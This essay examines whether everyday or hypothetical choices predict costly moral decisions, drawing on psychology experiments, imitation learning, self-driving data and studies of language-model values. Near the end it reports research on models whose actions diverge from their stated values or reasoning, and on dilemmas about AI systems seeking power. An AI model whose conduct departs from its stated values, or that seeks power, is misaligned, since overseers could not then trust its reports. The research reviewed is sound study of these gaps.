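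An observer who knew exactly how each rat weighed a few sugar pellets against a short delay could not have worked out the separate weight it gave to extreme outcomes. This may not apply to people, because rats have no moral commitments and these rats could learn from the extreme outcomes when they occurred. But if people's choices have a similar structure, the bookkeeper's attitude to losing £50 may be a poor guide to her attitude to losing her livelihood, even when honesty is not at stake.

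### How strong the link is

Hartshorne and May measured the link between one small act and another. No study described here gives a comparable figure for predicting a costly act from ordinary conduct. The studies of rescuers and donors compare groups, and even a large difference between groups can be of very little help in predicting what an individual will do.

Suppose that 60% of rescuers, but only 20% of other people, had parents who taught them to care about outsiders. If one person in 1,000 became a rescuer, someone with that upbringing had about a 0.3% chance of becoming one. That is nearly six times the chance for everyone else, so the upbringing matters a good deal. But an observer who predicted that everyone with this upbringing would hide refugees would be wrong about 997 of every 1,000.

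Everyday conduct probably predicts conduct under pressure best when the high-stakes choice resembles something the person already does. Mischel and Peake's findings suggest this, and so does the kidney donors' generosity with money, since sharing money with strangers and giving one of them a kidney both depend on how much the donor cares about strangers. A commitment to other people's welfare may therefore show in everyday life, particularly in how someone treats people who can do nothing in return.

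Commitments that require a person to defy an authority or the people around her are harder to detect. Ordinary decency is partly a habit of doing what others expect, and under the kind of pressure Milgram applied, that habit can lead to cruelty. The French game-show results suggest that past defiance is a better sign of defiance under pressure than past niceness is, but they are too weak to rely on. If the bookkeeper once refused to let a convenient mistake stand in a report her manager wanted to send, that refusal may be better evidence of how she would answer the offer than a year of accurate work that everyone was happy for her to do.

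## Whether imagined choices can replace real ones

An observer who has never seen the bookkeeper defy anyone could ask her what she would do if somebody offered her £20,000. Her answer would be a hypothetical choice, meaning what a person says she would do in a described situation with nothing at stake. Such answers are very easy to collect, and the observer can vary the offer as he likes. He could ask about £500, £5,000 and £50,000 in one afternoon and look for the amount at which her answer changes.

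A person's answer about whether they would refuse an offer could be misleading in two ways. First, people in general may say they would refuse more often than they really do. A researcher who knows the size of that gap can correct for it. Second, people who say they would refuse may be no more likely to refuse than people who say they would accept. No correction would help then, because the answers couldn't be used to predict what any individual would do.

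### Paying to spare someone pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it on protecting a stranger from electric shocks. There were 20 rounds. In each one, paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at full strength. A random draw then multiplied whatever money was left by up to ten, so someone who paid nothing could go home with £200. The participants met the stranger, felt a mild shock themselves, and watched the stranger's hand on what they took to be a live video feed. (It was a recording of someone receiving real shocks.)

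Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The people with real money kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. The researchers also asked 88 others to predict how real and imagined behaviour would differ, and 74% expected people to inflict less harm when the shocks were real. If the bookkeeper shares that belief, she could answer the observer in good faith and still be badly wrong.

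The gap is probably smaller than those averages suggest, because the two groups answered different questions. The people who read the description had to choose between spending the £20 to stop every shock and keeping the money. The average and spread of their answers exactly match two people keeping all £20 and 24 keeping nothing. The people with real money could compromise in every round, and they spent about £7.50 each on the stranger. Someone who would give up all £20 when the only alternative was to keep it all might give up only half if she could.

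In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the imagined version more and more like the real one. They gave 63 people a longer description and had 18 others complete the 20 rounds on a computer with imaginary money. Another 15 met the stranger and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more at each step, and the last group kept about as much as the people with real money. If answers varied about equally in those two groups, the group averages were within about 20p of each other, though a true difference of £3 could easily go undetected in samples this small.

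The researchers think that a bare description leaves people to imagine the situation, and that the rule against hurting others then influences them more than imaginary money does. Switching from one question to 20 small ones may also have mattered. Either way, "Would you take a bribe?" is a poor question to ask the bookkeeper. The observer would do better to describe the overdue rent, the man's manner and the envelope on the desk, and then ask her about one page of the accounts at a time.

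### Five mice or one

Different people made the real and imagined choices in that experiment, so it can't show whether one person's answer predicts her own conduct. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with 192 students at Ghent University. The students first read ten dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to harm the one to save the others.

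A week or two later, each student came to a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. In 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only imagined the situation. Of these, 34% said they would leave the shock to the five mice, while 16% of the students who faced the cages did so.

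Among students who imagined the mice, the odds of pressing the button (the chance of pressing it divided by the chance of not pressing it) were 2.14 times as high for each extra point on the five-point scale. That would raise a 66% chance of pressing to about 81%. Among students who saw the mice, the odds were only 1.35 times as high for each extra point, which would raise an 84% chance to about 88%. Only the result for students who imagined the mice was statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

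The paper drew four published commentaries. In the most damaging one, Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt argued that a significant result for the imagined choice and a non-significant result for the real one do not show that the two differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. The published figures imply that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.1 to 4.3 for the imagined choice and 0.7 to 2.7 for the real one, which overlap so much that the true ratios could be the same.

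In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this objection and call their study "dramatically underpowered" for that comparison. They still think the study gave good evidence that the questionnaire did not predict the real choice, because it had at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one in the imagined version. But the interval for the real choice includes 2.14, so the data do not exclude an association that strong, and the result is better read as a failure to find a link than as evidence that there is none.

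Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene combined the students' ratings differently and found a borderline link with what the students did. They also objected that trolley dilemmas are meant to reveal how people think, for instance why the same person would pull a lever but not push a man, rather than to predict who will do what. Bostyn and Roets replied that the dilemmas can serve both purposes. An observer of the bookkeeper needs them to predict behaviour.

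The students facing the cages were, on average, 55% sure that no shocks would come, so their choice was also partly imaginary. But leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results, and most students felt very uncomfortable.

The questionnaire did predict how students felt about the choice. Those who had approved more strongly of harming one to save several pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable. The bookkeeper's answer might similarly indicate whether she could take the money without feeling guilty, even if it did not reliably predict whether she would take it. That would still be some evidence of whether she values honesty.

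### Corrections that don't transfer

In both experiments, people were readier to cause pain in real choices than in imagined ones. Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford (2014) found the opposite shift when the harm was losing a meal. Their participants could intervene so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a donated meal. Fewer people intervened when the meals were real than when they were imaginary. An observer therefore can't apply one standard correction to what people say they would do.

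| Choice | Would act, imagined | Acted, real | Real odds ÷ imagined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% | 2.7 |
| Take one child's meal to save five meals (British participants) | 91% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Take one child's meal to save five meals (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% | 0.36 |

Bostyn and Roets suggest some reasons for the difference. The mice were in the room and faced immediate pain, while the children were on another continent and would miss the meals weeks later. The experiment had also paid for the meals, so the children would be better off whatever the participants did.

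The British and Chinese figures fell by different amounts, 11 and 24 percentage points, but the odds fell by a similar factor. If that similarity is not a coincidence, an observer could estimate a correction from one group of people and apply it to another group facing the same choice. It would not be safe to apply the correction to a different choice. For example, the factor from the choice involving mice would turn the Chinese participants' 73% into a prediction of 88%, when only 49% acted.

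*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of theories that divide moral judgement into emotion and reasoning, interprets the result with the mice as a response bias. On this account, people weigh the options the same way in both versions but are readier to act when the choice is real. In the noisy-choice model, that would add a constant to the difference in value between the options, which multiplies everyone's odds of acting by the same factor. The average could therefore shift even if people's values stayed the same and their imagined answers still predicted who would act.

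### Real people in the chairs

The Ghent researchers later used human volunteers. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, which Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues published in 2025, reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later, they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to give it to the third. In one version, redirecting the shock meant walking up to the third person, looking them in the eyes and pressing a button on their shoulder.

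According to the paper's abstract, the hypothetical answers predicted the real choices moderately well, though Bostyn himself calls the connection "only very modest". Suppose the correlation were 0.3, and half of the participants said they would redirect the shock and half actually did. Then 65% of those who said they would redirect it would do so, compared with 35% of the others. An observer who predicted the choices from those answers would be wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

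Physical closeness made no significant difference to people's real choices. It matters a great deal in imagined ones, where many people say they would divert a trolley with a switch but almost everyone refuses to push a man in front of it. Pressing a button on someone's shoulder is much milder than pushing him to his death, so the two results do not contradict each other. Still, a feature that strongly affects imagined choices may have little effect on real ones, and an observer who relied on imagined choices could easily overestimate its importance.

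Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that imagined choices can partly predict real ones years later. He brought back 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas online four or five years earlier. This time a trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses, and each person decided which bonuses it would destroy. Those who had always chosen the less harmful outcome in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to do so again, after allowing for age, sex and several other differences.

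Only the dilemmas with something to lose on both tracks test how people handle a moral conflict. When Dickinson counted only those, the difference fell to 7 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. When one track is empty, saving the bonuses harms nobody, so some of the consistency may come from people who read the instructions carefully on both occasions.

### The same choice a second time

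In the Ghent studies, participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the harm. If the single volunteer had taken the first shock, those who switched let the pair take the second. One participant said they had deliberately done the opposite of their first choice.

Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first decision revealed nothing about the second. This is compatible with two-thirds of people making the same choice twice. If 79% of participants redirect the shock on each occasion, whatever they did before, the chance that a person's two choices differ is 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or about a third. Most people would repeat their choice only because most people redirect the shock each time. An observer who knew the first choice would predict the second no better than one who knew only the 79% figure.

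Those who switched may have had stable values. Suppose one participant wants to minimise the total number of shocks. Another minds repeated suffering more, so she squares the number of shocks each volunteer has received and tries to keep the sum of those squares low. She counts a volunteer's second shock as three times as bad as the first, because the first adds 1 to the sum and the second adds 3.

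| Choice | Shocks each volunteer has had (single, pair) | Total | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: redirect to the single volunteer | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First round: do nothing | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second round, after redirecting: redirect again | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second round, after redirecting: do nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both participants redirect the first shock. In the second round, the first participant redirects again and the second does nothing. An observer who saw only the first round couldn't tell them apart. If he saw both rounds but didn't know they had the same volunteers, he would probably call the second participant inconsistent.

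People can also make the same choice for very different reasons. Some participants refused to actively harm anyone, some thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, and others wanted to leave the outcome to fate so that they would not be responsible for it. Any of these reasons could lead someone to do nothing, so an observer who assumed that people who did nothing were following a rule against harm would often be wrong.

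The same difficulty arises with high-stakes choices outside the laboratory. Suppose the bookkeeper reports a colleague for padding his expenses, and he loses his job and then his house. A year later she catches another colleague and says nothing. She may care about honesty as much as before but have learned how severely the firm punishes people. An observer needs to know what happened after the first report before taking her silence as evidence that she now cares less about honesty.

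The rate of switching in Ghent may not be typical, because the second choice came soon after the first and involved the same three people, which made taking turns an obvious solution. A bookkeeper who has refused one bribe has no similar reason to accept the next.

### What a "utilitarian" answer measures

Psychologists often call the choice to harm one person to save several "utilitarian", after the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. In four studies, Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) found little sign that people who give such answers have an impartial concern for everyone's good. People who gave more utilitarian answers tended to score higher on psychopathy, to be more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business, and to give less to charity. They were no more likely than others to think that people should make sacrifices to help distant strangers.

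An answer that looks like concern for the greater number may therefore reflect a weak aversion to harming people. Bostyn and colleagues found the same link with psychopathy in their questionnaire (a correlation of 0.24), but psychopathy did not predict which students pressed the button when they faced the cages. Dickinson also found that antisocial personality traits predicted immoral answers to his earlier hypothetical dilemmas but did not predict more immoral choices about real bonuses. Some findings about people who give utilitarian answers may apply only to how they answer questionnaires.

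Refusing to harm the one person is just as ambiguous. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) developed the CNI model to separate three influences on such answers, which are consequences, norms and a general preference for inaction. The researchers write several versions of each dilemma, so that acting sometimes does more good than harm and sometimes less, and a moral norm sometimes forbids the act and sometimes requires it. In the standard dilemma, acting breaks a norm but does more good than harm, and the model gives:

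P(refuse to act) = (1 − C) × (N + (1 − N) × I)

C is the probability that consequences determine the answer. N is the probability that the norm determines it when consequences don't. I is the probability that the person does nothing when neither determines the answer.

Suppose C is 0.2 for both the bookkeeper and a timid colleague. The bookkeeper's N and I are both 0.5. The colleague ignores norms, so his N is 0, but his I is 0.75. Both refuse to act in 60% of standard dilemmas. When a norm requires them to report a fraud but reporting it would do more harm than good, the chance of acting is (1 − C) × (N + (1 − N) × (1 − I)), which is 60% for the bookkeeper and 20% for her colleague. Hypothetical questions have an advantage here because an observer can ask about all of these cases but would be lucky to witness even one.

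### How steady the answers are

Answers to controversial moral questions are also unstable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their answers to controversial cases roughly 10 to 18% of the time.

An observer can reduce this error by asking more than once. If the bookkeeper departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, and each departure is independent, the majority of three answers will differ from her usual one about 5% of the time. But repeating the question doesn't remove a constant bias, just as averaging conduct doesn't. The people who imagined giving up all £20 might have given the same answer every time they were asked.

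### Using the answers

Imagined choices are most useful when researchers can also observe some people making the same choice for real. They can then estimate how far the average shifts between imagined and real choices, and adjust everyone's predicted odds by that factor. They can also check how well individual answers predict conduct, and move each prediction towards the group average if they predict it poorly. A hospital could do this with ethical decisions that its staff face every month. It should describe each case in detail, including what happened before it, and ask for reasons as well as a decision.

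The bookkeeper's offer is a much harder case, because no study has compared how bookkeepers respond to imagined and real £20,000 bribes. The experiments with mice, meals, volunteers and bonuses do not settle the question either, since the people choosing had nothing of their own at stake beyond their peace of mind. Only the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues made people pay to keep to a value, and its participants greatly overstated what they would give up. In a comment on Conway's essay in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kahane suggests that the moral dilemmas people care about go far beyond trolley problems. Temptation is one of the most common of these dilemmas, and the evidence for relying on imagined answers is weakest there.

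The observer can still learn something from her answer if he considers who would give it. Suppose 60% of bookkeepers would take the money and a tenth of those would admit it, while one in 100 of those who would refuse wrongly predicts that she would take it. If the bookkeeper says she would refuse, the chance that she would take the money falls only from 60% to about 58%, because nearly everyone gives that answer. If she says she would take it, the chance rises to about 94%. These figures are invented, but an admission will still tell the observer more than a denial whenever most people who would give in say that they would not.

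## What machines learn from records of mostly ordinary conduct

An observer who finds the bookkeeper's answer odd can ask her again, but a program that learns from people usually has only a record of what they happened to do, most of it ordinary. Training typically adjusts the program until it predicts that record well. If decisive choices are a tiny part of the record, the program can get nearly all its predictions right without learning anything about those choices.

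### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her conduct correctly 99% of the time. A model based on her actual goal could get all 100 days right, but if it makes two small mistakes about how she does the work, it scores 98% and looks worse.

The same thing happens when designers score a model on the probabilities it gives. A common score, where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, added up over all the days.

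| Model | Probability given to what she did, days 1–99 | Probability given to what she did, day 100 | Total penalty | Penalty if day 100 counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys dull tasks | 99% | 1% | 5.6 | 24.0 |
| She has a goal (small errors) | 95% | 95% | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| She has a goal (larger errors) | 90% | 90% | 10.5 | 11.0 |

The first model is wrong about what she wants, but its penalty is about half that of the third model, which is right. To match the first model's penalty, a goal model has to give her actual conduct a probability of about 94.6% every day. The first model's mistake shows up only when circumstances change. For example, if somebody offers her a shortcut to the goal, the first model predicts that she will decline and carry on with the dull work.

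Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a person's goal would also show in the details of her work, so a model that captured the goal would predict those details better. They reply that a more accurate account of structure has not always led to better predictions. Linguists think sentences have a tree structure, but for years the programs that predicted words best mostly treated language as a simple sequence. Today's much larger language models handle complicated grammar well without having trees built in, which suggests that training on prediction can find hidden structure when there is enough data. But grammar affects almost every sentence, while the sum for which a bookkeeper would falsify her accounts affects what she does on perhaps one day in eight years.

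A model may also treat the decisive day as an accident. In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to write a tedious paper and finishes it on the last. After she had put it off for six days, a noisy-choice model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A second model allowed for procrastination and never assigned a high probability to her not caring, so the added assumption improved the inference more than the extra days of data did.

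### Giving important days more weight

Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the "important" predictions, those closely tied to what the person wants, and concentrating on getting them right. In the example, counting day 100 five times puts both goal models well ahead, and a weight of about 2.1 is enough to put even the less accurate one ahead.

Giving one day extra weight makes the learner depend more on that day. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If day 100 counts five times, the record is equivalent to about 87 equally weighted days. If it counts as much as the other 99 together, the record is equivalent to only about four. A learner that gives the bookkeeper's one offer as much weight as all her ordinary days would be very sensitive to whether she was ill or frightened when the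 offer came.

Identifying the important days is harder, because anyone who could tell which choices reflect her values would already know a good deal about those values. A partial solution is to give more weight to days on which rival explanations predict different choices. The enjoyment model and the goal model make the same predictions for 99 days and opposite ones for day 100, and a program can find that day without first determining which model is right. This works only for explanations the designer has included, and only if the record contains a day that distinguishes them, so it can't help with the bookkeeper's 2,000 ordinary days.

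Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour would not be enough to establish what that person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. A model in which he values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in many hypothetical situations. Most people who knew him would still think that a machine meant to help him shouldn't offer him cigarettes.

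### Why decisive choices go unrecorded

The bookkeeper's eight-year record is unusual, because internet services hold enormous numbers of short records from different people and far fewer that follow one person for years. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with election polls that question a new sample each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away. Similarly, if separate samples show that 5% of bookkeepers falsified a page in each of two years, an observer of commitments would want to know whether the same people did it both times or twice as many did it once each, and the samples don't show which.

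Companies that track people for years mostly see what those people do online. Many people hardly use computers, and plenty of moral conduct happens offline. If a man spends the night with a dying neighbour, an internet company may learn only that his phone stayed in one place.

People also hide some choices on purpose, and some more than others. Suppose 1,000 bookkeepers are offered bribes, and 400 accept while 600 refuse. Auditors later discover 10% of the acceptances, but only 1% of those who refused report the offer. The public record then contains 40 acceptances and six refusals. A program trained on that record would put the acceptance rate at 87%, when the true rate is 40%. A program trained on the firms' accounts would have no record of the offers.

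Even when a camera captures the crucial moment, somebody has to decide what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex. If software labels the blow as an action, it treats the reflex as evidence of the pilot's values.

Books and news can supply the unusual conduct that these records lack, but they leave out most ordinary conduct. An editor has little reason to report that a bookkeeper kept honest accounts, and novelists mostly write about people in trouble. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and another behaves well in the same situation. A language model trained on half of its 1,387 sentences could tell good behaviour from bad in the other half about 91% of the time. However, the strip can't show how often children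 misbehave, because its format requires a misdeed every time.

Frazier and colleagues turned to stories partly because people find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. A story can describe a clerk resisting temptation, which a ledger never shows. Stories are therefore useful for learning which acts people approve of, but they are poor evidence of how often people act that way, and even poorer evidence of what a particular bookkeeper would do.

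### Small errors that grow

Some programs copy an expert's actions instead of inferring what she wants, a method researchers call behaviour cloning. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how badly small errors can accumulate when such a program acts on its own.

Suppose the program has a chance ε of choosing wrongly at each step of a task with H steps, and each wrong step costs at most 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result as:

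expected loss ≤ min(H, ε × H²)

The square comes from the program's inability to get back on track. A first mistake takes it into a situation that the expert never showed it, where it may go on making mistakes until the end. There are H steps at which the first mistake could happen, each with a probability of at most ε, and each could spoil up to H steps. For a program that errs once in 1,000 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is:

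| Steps in the task | If each mistake affects only one step | If the program never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

A record of good conduct is especially likely to lack examples of recovering from a lapse. The bookkeeper never signed a false page, so her record doesn't show how to correct one. A machine that copied her for 2,000 days and then entered a false figure would have no example of admitting it. It might treat the figure as correct and adjust the next page to match.

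One remedy is to let the program act, then ask the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached. Ross, Bagnell and a colleague developed this into a method called DAgger in 2011. It works well when the expert could have repaired the damage from the program's mistakes, but some false accounts ruin a creditor before anyone notices. Using it to teach moral conduct would also mean asking the bookkeeper about situations she has never faced, and what people say they would do is an unreliable guide to what they do.

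In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the squared growth is avoidable under certain conditions. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the program uses one rule throughout and can learn the expert's rule, the number of demonstrations it needs grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. In their tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the program worse relative to the expert. But they also proved that the squared growth can be unavoidable when the expert's choices are partly random, as the noisy-choice model assumes people's are.

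The other condition may fail too. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found in simulations that when a program could not reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, its errors grew strongly with the length of the task. The paper suggests that this mismatch may be a more basic cause of growing errors than a shortage of data. A program that sees only the bookkeeper's pages, and none of what she knows about the people who rely on them, probably cannot reproduce her behaviour exactly either.

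Robots that make continuous movements face a harder problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that their errors can grow exponentially, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (October 2026) reported that letting a robot replan often stopped an error from growing but seldom made it shrink. It recommends training recovery explicitly by exposing the robot to deviations. *Physical AI* (October 2026), a survey, also warns that a program can copy demonstrations very accurately and still fail if they don't cover the situations it meets. When teaching a machine values, the equivalent would be to collect examples of people who did wrong and then put it right, though most designers would look first for people who had done nothing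 wrong.

### The curse of rarity

The best measurements of how rarely decisive moments occur come from work on self-driving cars. In 2024, Liu and Feng argued in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain very little information about them. Ordinary moments often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, but the usual methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios only up to about 1,000 to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

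Their mathematical argument concerns how a neural network learns. Each example suggests a small correction to the network, and the network follows the average. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the examples are critical, and the corrections from ordinary examples cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then add noise but no information. If their corrections are typically as large as those from critical examples, then:

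variance using all the data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only critical data

With one critical example in 1,000, keeping the ordinary examples makes the average correction at least 1,000 times more variable. Liu and Feng say the assumptions behind this result hold only approximately, and best at the start of training. An observer of the bookkeeper doesn't have quite the same problem, because he can calculate that her ordinary days carry little information and give them little weight. A network that has to learn which examples are informative may give the ordinary ones too much weight.

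Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, by searching records of 6,391,012 miles of driving for unusual and difficult situations, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. Software flagged 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, leaving 0.03% of the total. At that rate, we would expect less than one such day in the bookkeeper's 2,000.

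Xu and colleagues also tested whether accurately predicting a driver's path means driving well. They asked trained raters to score possible paths for safety, legality and other qualities. Models whose paths were closer to the recorded one tended to get better ratings, but the relationship was loose. One model was among the best at matching the recorded path, yet its rating was well below most of the others. This is an example of the 99-day problem in a real dataset. Training on the rare scenes helped a little, raising one simple model's average rating from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10.

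Researchers who collect rare events have to decide which ones matter. *nuReasoning* (2026) counts an unusual scene as valuable only if it clearly changes what the car does, for example by making it brake or swerve. That rule is reasonable for cars but would be bad for finding commitments. When the bookkeeper refuses a bribe, she signs another honest page, as she did the day before. A filter for changes in behaviour would keep the bribes people took and discard the ones they refused. A refused bribe is a kind of near miss, and Liu and Feng point out in an earlier version of their paper, from 2022, that training needs near misses as well as crashes because a learner also has to see danger avoided.

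Recording rare, dangerous situations by driving more is expensive because each extra hour on the road yields mostly common scenes (*Dash2Sim*, 2026). Engineers therefore also create these situations artificially. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that AI-trained virtual vehicles could make testing thousands of times faster. But *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that programs that generate dangerous scenes may produce physically implausible or repetitive ones. Researchers still lack standard ways to check for these faults. Invented scenarios about bribery would have similar faults if their writers had never been offered a bribe.

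Besides collecting more rare data, Liu and Feng suggest building systems that reason better from ordinary data, much as people learn to drive in under 100 hours. Similarly, an observer might hope to infer a person's commitments from their other values. Finally, Liu and Feng suggest making critical events less frequent, for instance with roadside sensors that warn of hidden dangers. A machine acting for the bookkeeper could do something similar by passing any unusual offer to her instead of guessing her answer.

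The comparison with driving has a limit. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should avoid a cyclist, so a rare driving scene tests whether the car can do so. The bookkeeper already knows how to sign an honest page, so the offer made to her tests what she wants, and a thousand examples of other people's answers would not settle that.

### What a preference dataset contains

Language models learn partly from records of people's judgements. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

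*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examines which values such records contain. Five researchers labelled 6,501 items from a dataset published by Anthropic, giving each item one of seven values. Their labels agreed closely on a trial set of 200 items, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Value | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% |
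| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.12% |

More than two-thirds of the items were about finding things out, such as where to get a flu vaccination. Obi and colleagues then trained a program to label three whole datasets. Justice and rights was the least common label in all three, applying to about eight of the 19,578 items (0.04%) in one of them. The researchers argue that so few examples cannot cover the many forms that questions of justice take.

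How often a value appears in the data doesn't measure how much a model trained on that data will care about it. The reward model learns from the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. In Anthropic's dataset, the program found justice and rights in 1.76% of the preferred answers and 1.76% of the rejected ones, and the shares for wisdom and information seeking also differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Anything the reward model learns about justice from these comparisons must therefore come from something other than how often it appears in the preferred answers.

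If the program's labels are right, 1.76% of the roughly 169,000 comparisons is still almost 3,000. A few hundred choices near a person's threshold can locate it precisely, so 3,000 might be plenty if they involved difficult trade-offs. The audit can't show whether they do, because each item has only one label. In one example, a user wants to rob his dentist and the assistant tells him this is a crime. The researchers labelled it as duty, although it also involves a conflict between duty and giving the user what he wants. Counting such conflicts would give better evidence of commitment than counting topics.

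Obi and colleagues also found harmful answers among the preferred ones, including an insulting reply to a user who asked how to make society worse for women. With so few examples about rights, a handful of bad ones could seriously distort what a model learns about them. The people who compared the answers had nothing at stake, so even a balanced dataset would record what they approved of rather than what they would give up for it.

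### Testing language models when values conflict

Researchers can compare a language model's ordinary conduct with its conduct in dilemmas much more easily than they can a person's. They can give the same model thousands of dilemmas in a day, with no memory carried over from one to the next.

The largest study of ordinary conduct is *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They took 700,000 anonymised conversations between users and the company's model, Claude, from one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer involved some judgement. They used Claude to read these and identified 3,307 values that Claude had expressed. Practical values such as helpfulness and professionalism were the most common. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%.

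Anthropic suggested that the cases of resistance might show Claude's deepest values, as a person's core values may show when she has to take a stand. This applies to a machine the view that choices reveal values when they require sacrifice. But Claude doesn't obviously give up anything by refusing a harmful request, and its developers trained it to refuse many such requests, so resistance may be as routine for Claude as helpfulness.

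Other researchers construct the conflicts themselves. Andy Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, built a system called ConflictScope, which writes scenarios that set two values against each other. They compared what models chose from a list of options with what they did when a simulated user asked for help. In the open conversations, the models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy, so a multiple-choice test would have overstated their caution. Adding a detailed ranking of values to a model's instructions brought its conduct 14% closer to that ranking.

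In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch. They asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed those values and actions that went against them. Across 14,800 actions, covering 12 cultures and 11 social topics, the models' choices often didn't match their stated values.

In driving, there can be another kind of mismatch, between the actions a model describes and the path it then plans. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models on rare road scenes. Depending on the model, the path left out at least one described action in 50 to 97% of scenes. That measure is strict because a single omission counts, and on average the models carried out between half and about three-quarters of the actions they described.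 When the path and the description disagreed, the described action was usually better. The model that planned the best paths carried out every action it described in only 14% of scenes.

Wagner and colleagues used rare scenes because ordinary ones would have hidden the mismatch between their models' stated reasoning and their driving. On an empty road, almost any simple path fits almost any sensible reasoning. The models probably failed to convert their reasoning into steering, which is quite different from valuing one thing and choosing another. But the result is a reason not to trust a model's stated plans just because they match its actions in ordinary situations.

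These mismatches would matter less if answers to dilemmas predicted behaviour elsewhere. Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested this with AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas about risks such as an AI system seeking power. They ranked each model's values by how often the model chose them over other values. The rankings helped to predict which models would behave badly on HarmBench, a separate test of responses to harmful requests. This is better evidence than the mouse experiments provided about people, because it links one set of choices to a different set, although both sets came from tests.

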